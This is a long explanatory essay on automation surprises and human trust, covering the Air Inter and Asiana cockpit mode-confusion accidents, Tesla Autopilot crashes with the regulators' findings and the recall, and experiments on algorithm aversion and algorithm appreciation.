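On 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain at night, in cloud, while approaching Strasbourg. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the autopilot was still on about a second before impact, and the crew had not tried to stop the descent.

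On the A320, pilots use the same knob and small window to set either a descent angle or a descent rate, depending on the mode. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute in the other, called vertical speed mode. The approach required the 3.3-degree angle, which at normal approach speed means descending at about 800 feet per minute. The accident aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, and the Commission of Investigation found that it was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode.

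The two readings can be compared using

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle).

A descent rate of 800 feet per minute gives a 3.3-degree path at a ground speed of about 137 knots. The aircraft was flying faster than that and hit the mountain at 190 knots. At that speed, ignoring wind, a 3.3-degree path would have required a descent rate of 1,110 feet per minute. Descending at 3,300 feet per minute gives an angle of almost 10 degrees, about three times as steep as it should have been. The Commission put the final angle at about 11 degrees.

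The aircraft began its descent from 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon near the airport, and struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, 8.2 miles from the beacon. A 3.3-degree path loses about 350 feet per mile, or 980 feet over those 2.8 miles. On that path the aircraft would have been at about 4,000 feet, well above the mountain's 2,710-foot summit.

No one knows for certain how the crew came to set that rate. The Commission kept three hypotheses. In two, the pilots were wrong about the active mode or about what the selected number meant. The third was that a fault in the control panel corrupted a correct entry, which the Commission thought very improbable but could not rule out. It also could not prove that the layout of the controls had caused the accident.

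In all three hypotheses, the crew were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway and failed to notice how fast it was descending. Sixteen seconds before impact, the captain said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", and the co-pilot then went back to discussing their alignment. The Commission's explanation is close to Moray and Inagaki's account of monitoring, in which confidence in a system allows a pilot to assume between checks that it has behaved as expected. A pilot who expects to descend at 800 feet per minute can reasonably attend to something else for 30 seconds, but at 3,300 feet per minute the aircraft loses 1,650 feet in that time.

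### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reported in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) that three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The weather was clear enough for the crew to make a visual approach.

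The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. The table shows how the autothrottle responded to his actions. It draws on the NTSB's account and on *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, an entry in the aviation safety reference work SKYbrary.

| What the pilot did | What he was trying to do | Autothrottle mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued the approach | Descend at the selected speed | Speed | Adjusted thrust to hold that speed |
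| Selected "flight level change" | Descend faster | Thrust | Supplied thrust for a climb |
| Turned off the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | Stop the climb | Hold | Stopped controlling airspeed |
| Lowered the nose | Get back to the correct path | Hold | Left the engines at idle |

Flight level change mode takes an aircraft to the selected altitude. The pilot chose it to descend, but it made the aircraft climb because the crew had already set 3,000 feet, the altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft was below that. He moved the levers to idle, which was a sensible response if the unwanted climb was the only problem, but this also put the autothrottle into hold. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's description of this as the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control".

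According to SKYbrary, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to hold. They expected the autothrottle to control the speed, as it had a minute earlier, and with the engines at idle the aircraft became too slow as well as too low. The crew also did not switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same moment, as their procedure for visual approaches required. According to the trade publication AIN's *Asiana 214*, doing so would incidentally have reset the autothrottle to control the speed again.

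### Two state machines

Asaf Degani, Michael Heymann and John Rushby developed a formal account of such surprises around 2000. They treat the machine as a *state machine*, a list of states with rules for which state follows each event. The user's mental model is a second state machine, usually with fewer states. Both receive the same events, and a surprise occurs when an event takes them to states that don't match.

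Take a much simplified autopilot in a climb to 10,000 feet, with three states:

- **Climb.** The aircraft climbs at the rate set by the pilot and will level off at 10,000 feet.
- **Capture.** The aircraft is close to 10,000 feet and is levelling off. The autopilot enters this state by itself.
- **Unlimited.** The aircraft climbs at the set rate and will not level off.

A wheel sets the rate of climb. In the climb state, turning the wheel changes only the rate, but in the capture state it also cancels the levelling-off and moves the autopilot to the unlimited state. The pilot's model has only two states, "will level off" and "will not level off", and in both of them the wheel changes only the rate.

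| Event | Machine | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| The climb begins | Climb | Will level off |
| The aircraft nears 10,000 feet | Capture | Will level off |
| The pilot turns the wheel | Unlimited | Will level off |

After the second event, the pilot has missed a mode change but still predicts correctly. The third event makes the prediction wrong. If the pilot had turned the wheel a few seconds sooner, nothing unexpected would have happened, so a pilot could turn it early enough on many flights and grow more confident in a false model of the autopilot.

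The general condition can be written in one line. Let *M*(*s*, *e*) be the state that the machine enters when event *e* occurs in state *s*, and let *U* be the corresponding rule in the user's model. Let *v*(*s*) be the user's description of machine state *s*. The user's model is adequate if

*v*(*M*(*s*, *e*)) = *U*(*v*(*s*), *e*)

for every event and every state that the machine can reach. In the example, this fails when *s* is capture and *e* is a turn of the wheel. The left side is then "will not level off" and the right side is "will level off".

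Designers can therefore test predictability before anyone flies the aircraft. A user's model can be much simpler than the machine, as long as it merges only states whose differences never affect what the user needs to predict. Rushby showed that a model checker, a program that explores every reachable combination of states, could automatically find mismatches between the two. When he tried it on an MD-88 airliner's autopilot, it found a surprise much like the one in the example.

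Both accidents can be described in these terms. Under the more likely hypotheses for Air Inter 148, when the crew set the descent, either their model already had the autopilot in the wrong mode or they misinterpreted the number. At San Francisco, the pilot's model did not include the fact that pulling back the levers would stop the automatic control of airspeed.

The method's weak point is that someone has to write down the user's model. Analysts can take it from the training manual, but in the simulator study some pilots could recite how the autothrottle worked and still failed to apply this knowledge during the take-off. A design that passes the check is predictable for a person who knows the model, sees the display and remembers both at the right moment. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, distinguishes three such difficulties: misidentifying the current mode, failing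 to understand how it behaves, and failing to predict what follows.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes and fewer exceptions. In the example, a designer could keep the 10,000-foot limit in force when the pilot turns the wheel, which would make the pilot's two-state model correct. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, but they acknowledge that airlines want different features and that different conditions favour different methods. Their evidence is indirect, because none of their experiments compared cockpits with many modes to cockpits with few. They found that pilots already used only a small set of modes, and that in busy phases of flight experienced pilots preferred simpler modes that changed mainly at the pilot's command.

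Designers can keep the existing modes and announce each change, so that pilots know what the automation is doing. Cockpits already do this, with limited success. The main flight displays show modes in green or white text, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), yet none of the three pilots at San Francisco noticed the change to hold mode. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are often busy.

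An incident described in Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* suggests that making mode changes more noticeable may not be enough to prevent confusion. A crew changed the selected altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, and the autopilot reverted to vertical speed mode. The aircraft alerted them with a triple click, a white box around the new mode and ten seconds of flashing guidance bars. It still began a descent that reached 2,600 feet per minute. The pilots took over by hand, and the aircraft climbed again after sinking from about 2,950 feet to 2,100. One incident cannot establish whether the pilots missed the alerts or did not realise what the new mode would do. An alert that only names a mode relies on the pilot to remember what that mode does.

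Feedback on what the system will do next addresses that step. After the Strasbourg accident, the Commission of Investigation recommended showing the target rate or angle on the main flight display, in units that no one could confuse. A crew that reads "3,300 feet per minute" does not need to remember which mode the panel is in. Sarter and Woods went further and proposed a display of the system's recent behaviour and predicted path, though they noted that the prediction would have to allow for later events. The argument for such displays is strong, since the pilots in their study were bad at predicting what the system would do. But Sarter and Woods reported no trial of one, and wrote that researchers had barely begun the work needed to give designers practical advice.

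### Were the crews at fault?

One can object that these pilots should have known their aircraft and watched their instruments. The instruments show airspeed and altitude in every mode, and either crew would have avoided its accident by watching them, even without knowing which mode was active. The NTSB attributed the probable cause of the Asiana 214 accident mainly to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, monitored the airspeed inadequately and were slow to abandon the landing. In *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the accident, the NTSB also noted that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible and that the pilot lacked critical manual flying skills.

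The pilots in both cases had little experience on the aircraft type. The Asiana pilot had flown more than 9,000 hours, but UPI (2013) reported that only 43 of them were on the 777. The Air Inter captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The Commission of Investigation cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on an aircraft of this generation to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it.

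The simulator study gives this objection some support. None of the six trainees knew what would happen in too steep a climb, compared with nine of the 14 experienced pilots. Five of the trainees, but only two of the experienced pilots, at least once entered a new target and forgot to activate a mode to pursue it. Practice clearly helps, but five pilots with an average of about 1,000 hours of experience still couldn't predict a mode change that their colleagues had often reported as a surprise. Only four of the 20 participants included the autothrottle when they described an aborted take-off, so at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots left it out. Blaming the individual doesn't explain much when most trained users make the same mistake.

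*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* argues that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. The NTSB's findings fit this, as the contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. A review by the American aviation regulator, reported by David Learmount in the 1990s, likewise criticised pilot training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design.

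Better training and better design are therefore compatible, but design is more dependable. Training has to reach every pilot, who then has to recall it under pressure in a situation that may come up once in a career. Changing an ambiguous display helps every crew, including one with 60 hours' experience. A clearer display would not have made the Asiana pilots look at their airspeed, though, because they had left the speed to the autothrottle, and people watch a task less after delegating it. A system that hands a task back to the crew needs to make sure that someone has taken it over.

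## Tesla Autopilot and driver attention

Drivers usually have no training in their car's automation and only a few seconds to correct a mistake about it, whereas airline pilots train for months on their aircraft's autopilot and may have a minute or more. The American carmaker Tesla has sold two systems that steer, brake and accelerate. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and a set distance behind the vehicle in front. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also follows a route, changes lanes and handles junctions. Both require the driver to watch the road the whole time.

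### The SAE levels

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or helps briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
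| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Autopilot combines a cruise control that follows the car ahead with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer. Each feature alone is level 1 automation, and together they make a level 2 system. Autopilot acts without waiting for approval and relies on the driver to overrule its mistakes.

A level 2 system may fail without warning, so the driver has to notice the failure. A level 3 system has to detect that it is reaching its limits and give the driver time to take over, and the driver may do something else until then. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a level 3 system that Nevada and California approved in 2023, takes over watching the road only in dense motorway traffic at up to 40 mph. The levels define the tasks of the driver and the system, but courts still decide who pays after a crash.

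Suppose a level 2 car needs its driver to intervene once every 5,000 miles. Someone who commutes 20 miles a day would go 250 working days, about a year, between interventions, and would have to watch the road closely on every one of those days. If Tesla made the system ten times more reliable, the driver would have to watch just as closely but would go about ten years between interventions. In the gauge experiments, steady reliability weakened people's monitoring, so making a level 2 system more reliable can make its driver less attentive.

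### How the car checks attention

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how Autopilot checked driver attention in 2018. Its Autosteer feature measured torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. When the car was following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph, Autosteer gave its first warning after three minutes without torque, in which time a car travelling at 65 mph covers more than three miles.

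The first warning was a flashing light and a message. A sound followed 15 seconds later, and another 10 seconds after that. If the driver still did nothing for five seconds, the car sounded a continuous chime, turned on its hazard lights and stopped in its lane. Three audible warnings within an hour locked the driver out of Autosteer until they switched the car off and on again.

Tesla later shortened the wait before a warning to 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. European rules already required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars there complied, so the three-minute wait in America was a design choice rather than a technical limit.

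The NTSB's more basic objection was that torque shows where a driver's hand is but not where the driver is looking. A light touch might not register, while pressing a button on the wheel reset the timer. Cadillac was already using an infrared camera to track the driver's head. Tesla began monitoring drivers with its cabin camera in 2021, and in 2024 made the camera the main check in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with torque as the fallback when the camera cannot see the driver's eyes.

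A camera should be able to detect a driver looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. The timing of prompts also matters. The NTSB cites an experiment in which drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven.

### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on a highway in Mountain View, California. A paved triangle, called a gore, separated his lane from an exit on the left, and one of the lines marking it had faded. The car steered into the gore and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The engineer died in hospital that afternoon.

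| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| Last 19 minutes | Autopilot was on throughout |
| Last 15 minutes | His hands left the wheel several times for over 10 seconds, without a warning |
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer turned left, towards the gore |
| 3.9 seconds | The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 |
| Impact | The car was doing 71 mph |

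The driver neither braked nor steered. The car's separate collision-avoidance system gave no alert because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a crash barrier. Phone logs showed that a game was on the screen at the time of the crash and had been active on his drive to work every day that week. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore and the driver failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also found that he would probably have survived if the highway authorities had replaced a crash cushion that another car had flattened 11 days earlier.

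The driver knew about the fault. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records show two earlier occasions, apparently at the same place, when it steered left and he corrected it within two seconds with his hands on the wheel. Investigators found these in 15 days of records and could not rule out others.

Lee and See would call his trust specific, since he knew what the fault was and where it occurred. But he didn't adjust his reliance to match, at least that morning. A fault that appears only on some trips is hard to guard against, even for a driver who knows about it, because the uneventful trips give him no reason to look up. If the car had swerved there every day, he would probably have steered that stretch himself.

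Tesla responded that it had told drivers to pay attention. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and drivers had to accept a notice about keeping their hands on the wheel before they could use Autosteer. In the notice, Tesla called the feature "Beta", a label for unfinished software, and said it used the word to encourage vigilance.

Tesla also said in the manual that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on wherever it could detect lane markings. In 2017, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads. Five responded by describing steps they were taking. Tesla told investigators that such limits did not apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway in Delray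 Beach, Florida, much as another had in Williston, in the same state, three years earlier. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had created a system "designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse".

### The regulator's review of 956 crashes

The NTSB can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can seek recalls, began its own investigation in 2021 after Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and set aside 489 because the data were poor, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups.

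| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to |
| Low traction | 145 | The car left the road on a wet or slippery surface |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver turned off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with good enough records, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

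These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up in time, so they cannot show how often Autopilot users look away. They do show that the attention check was too weak, because NHTSA found that the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged.

The accidental overrides are cases of mode confusion. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer, but the cruise control kept holding the speed. The car then drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

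When a driver steered by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed lane-keeping, so a driver who believed the car was still steering would be wrong only for a moment. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could also discourage drivers from taking part in the steering at all.

### The recall and its remedy

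Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars, which was every American model with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

- An optional setting that lets drivers turn on Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With this setting, an accidental override also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
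- Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls off the highway.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver turns on Autopilot.
- A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available.
- Larger warning text, placed higher on the screen in two of the models.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 99%, by January 2026. Recalls of mechanical parts rarely reach such a high share of owners.

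In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the update. This number is hard to interpret because it came from a preliminary search, and a fair comparison with earlier crashes would require the updated cars' mileage. Twenty crashes in four and a half months looks like an improvement on the year to August 2023, in which NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types, or 18 a month.

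NHTSA engineers tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla's remedy for mode confusion, the one-pull setting, was off by default in the recalled cars, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving. Drivers who don't know about a mode are unlikely to look through a menu for the setting that removes it.

### Other carmakers' safeguards

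Other carmakers' systems also had weak safeguards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems from nine carmakers. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), one system was acceptable (Teammate in the Lexus LS), two were marginal and 11 were poor. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were both rated poor, as Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot, similar automated driving systems rated 'poor' by safety group* reported.

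The ratings criteria include how a system monitors drivers, how it reminds them to pay attention and what it does if they do not respond. The ratings do not measure how often the cars crash. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier because Autopilot combined a weak check on attention with few limits on where and how drivers could use it.

### What the names suggest

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers mostly use words such as "assist" or "team". One defence of the name is that an aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision, but the name conveys this only to people who already know that.

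In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the IIHS tested how the names of level 2 systems affect what drivers think is safe while using them. He surveyed about 2,000 drivers, telling them each system's name but not its maker. Of those who heard "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the others.

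The survey measured first impressions, not what owners do. The driver in Mountain View watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, and his wife recalled that someone had told him to keep his hands on the wheel. A more modest name would have done little to change his mind. Names probably matter most for new users and people who borrow or rent a car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it accepted a judge's findings against the company and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla removed "Autopilot" from its marketing there and avoided the suspension, according to news published alongside Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full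 Self-Driving" in 2024. It renamed that system "Tesla Assisted Driving" while seeking approval in the European Union in 2026, according to the Swedish report *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* from Dagens PS.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says Autopilot makes its cars safer. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot on and one for every 1.29 million miles driven without it. It gave the American average as one crash for every 670,000 miles. By these figures, Teslas using Autopilot travel more than ten times as far between crashes as the average American car.

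The two rates cover different kinds of crashes. NHTSA explains that Tesla mostly learns of a crash only when an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or another explosive safety device goes off. The national average includes many milder crashes, since airbags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. If the average included only airbag crashes, it would be one per 3.7 million miles (670,000 / 0.18), and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from tenfold to twofold.

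That correction is too severe, because Tesla also counts crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fires. Taken literally, the correction would mean that a Tesla without Autopilot is almost three times as likely to crash as the average car. Tesla's crash count is also incomplete. A crash can destroy the antenna the car needs to report it, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla.

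Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot avoids the difference in counting, and their crash rates still differ by a factor of five and a half. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and they tend to take over when driving gets difficult. A fair comparison would match the cars by road, weather and driver. IIHS president David Harkey said in Automotive Fleet's *Automated Driving Systems Get Poor Marks in New Ratings System* (2024) that there was "little evidence" that partial automation makes driving safer.

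Even if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, better driver monitoring could still prevent many of the crashes that remain. A reliable average crash rate would therefore not settle the dispute over safeguards.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a Miami jury considered Tesla's argument about responsibility in a case over a fatal crash. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

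Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. McGee accepted fault but testified that he had trusted the technology too much. In August 2025 the jury assigned most of the blame to him and about a third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm WSHB, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

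Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, given that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. In a brief filed in July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's page on the case lists the appeal as pending.

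The objection about standard features is partly convincing, since most of the industry also got poor ratings. It is less convincing for restrictions on where a driver can use the system. The NTSB had asked for these in 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, and Tesla had already stated in its manual where Autosteer was unsuitable.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

NHTSA has since turned its attention to Full Self-Driving, which it is examining in two separate cases. The first is about poor visibility. It began in October 2024, and in March 2026 NHTSA raised it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the case covers 3.2 million cars and that the decision was prompted by nine crashes, one of them fatal.

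Tesla's software is supposed to detect when something such as glare or dust is impairing its cameras, and to alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified in Tesla's responses, the car had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When an alert comes so late, the driver has to judge what the cameras can see, which is difficult from the driver's seat.

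NHTSA opened the second case, on traffic violations, in October 2025, and it covers 2.88 million cars. NHTSA had 58 reports of cars running red lights, changing lanes into oncoming traffic and similar violations, according to a Xinhua story in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. In six reports, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver who sees the car slow down for most red lights has little reason to expect it to run the next one, and very little time to react when it does.

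Meanwhile, Tesla has relaxed its demands on the driver. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the latest version of the system would allow texting at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Laws against texting while driving still applied. California, for example, forbids drivers to hold and operate a phone. The driver also remained responsible for noticing the system's mistakes, so it was still not a level 3 system.

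On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a closed section of highway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the 22-year-old driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed this. If his account is true, the monitoring failed to detect a sleeping driver, who should be much easier to spot than one whose mind has wandered.

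## Experiments on how errors change trust

The drivers in these crashes relied on their cars too much. People also stop using automation that performs better than they do, often after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. An "algorithm" here is any fixed rule that turns data into a forecast, including a simple statistical formula.

### Choosing between a model and oneself

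Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with almost 2,400 people. In three, participants acted as a business school admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. In the other two, participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. For each task, the researchers had built a statistical model that used the same kinds of information.

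Four of the experiments compared groups with different experience. One group made practice forecasts and then saw the right answers, a second saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or a person's to determine their bonus, and could not combine the two. That person was the participant in most of the experiments and an earlier participant in one.

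The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every experiment. People's average error was 15 to 29% larger in forecasts about business students and 90 to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing a person's forecasts did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the person.

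Some participants had reason not to choose the model. In the first business school experiment, about a third of those who saw both sets of forecasts did not see the model do better, because 15 practice forecasts are a small sample. Choosing the model would also have earned participants only about 40 cents more on average, and some may have been willing to give that up to use their own judgement. But in the larger airline experiment, about 90% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Those who saw it do better were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

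That experiment, with 1,036 participants, also measured what people believed.

| Participants' estimate | Had seen no forecasts | Had seen both sets | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model would rank exactly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank exactly, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| The model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Their own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

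People at first greatly overestimated how often the model would be exactly right, so some loss of confidence was a correction. But they overcorrected on average error, overestimating the model's by about 50% while judging their own accurately. They still thought the model was better than they were on both measures, so their beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain their choices. Among people who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

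Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The ability to learn was irrelevant in these experiments, because participants got no feedback on the forecasts that counted, and the airline experiments had only one such forecast. In other settings, it is often a good reason to forgive a person's errors but not a formula's.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

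If people dislike having to accept a model's mistakes, a little control over its forecasts might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with forecasts of 20 school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They told participants that the model was wrong by 17.5 points on average. The table shows how many participants chose the model over their own forecasts, depending on what control they had over it.

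| Control over the model's forecasts | First experiment (288 people) | Second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 points | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 points | not tested | 68% |
| Replace any 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |

Letting people adjust a forecast by up to 2 points raised their use of the model almost as much as letting them adjust it by up to 10. On average, people used only part of their allowance, adjusting by 5 points when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 points when it was 2.

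A tight limit also caps the damage. If a forecast is wrong by *e* and the user moves it by *a*, the new error is at most

*e* + |*a*|.

In a later experiment on the same task, the average error was 18.2 points for people who used the model unchanged and 24.5 for people who used only their own forecasts. If 47% use the model, as in the group that could not adjust it, the average error is about 21.5. If 68% use it and every one of their 1.3-point adjustments goes in the wrong direction, the average is about 21.1, which is still slightly better. The same calculation for the 10-point limit gives 23.6, so that limit reduces error only if people's adjustments are reasonably good. They were good enough in the experiments, where every group that could adjust the model made smaller errors than the group that could not.

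Limiting the number of changes is riskier than limiting their size. In an airline version of the experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let one group replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. In this group, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of people who could not change its forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate because the larger changes offset the gain from more people choosing the model.

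The later experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect persists after people see their errors. Participants first made ten forecasts using an assigned method. Half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 points, and a quarter could adjust them freely. They then learned how large their errors had been and picked a method for ten more forecasts. Only the people who had to accept the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied with their method, although their results had been slightly better. When they chose again, 12% of them picked the model without adjustments, compared with 30% of the people who had been able to adjust it. Most people in every group wanted to keep some control.

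This remedy increases reliance, which is an improvement only if the system performs well enough to justify it. The model was better than the participants, so almost anything that made them use it helped. The same small concession might also keep people using a poor model, particularly as participants who were given the concession reacted less to news of their errors. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a model much worse than these two.

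A limit on how much people can adjust a forecast can also block the most important corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced errors but their small ones didn't help. The experts presumably made large changes when they knew something the computer didn't, such as a planned promotion. A rule that allows a few large changes and discourages small ones would work better for such experts.

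The effect may also be less dependable than the original figures suggest. A replication with online participants, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly confirmed it.

Partial control is harder to arrange for an AI agent. A user can adjust a sales forecast by 2%, but an action such as deleting a folder cannot usefully be adjusted by a small percentage. The nearest equivalent is to let the user edit the agent's plan before it starts. But changing one step can alter the whole outcome, so keeping edits small does not limit the damage they can do.

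### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone doing a task received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

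They measured reliance as the weight a person gave to the advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0%, and someone who adopts it completely scores 100%. In the first task, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds. A person whose first guess was 150 pounds would move to about 156 with a score of 45%, and to about 154 with a score of 30%.

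| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Next week's rank of pop songs | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

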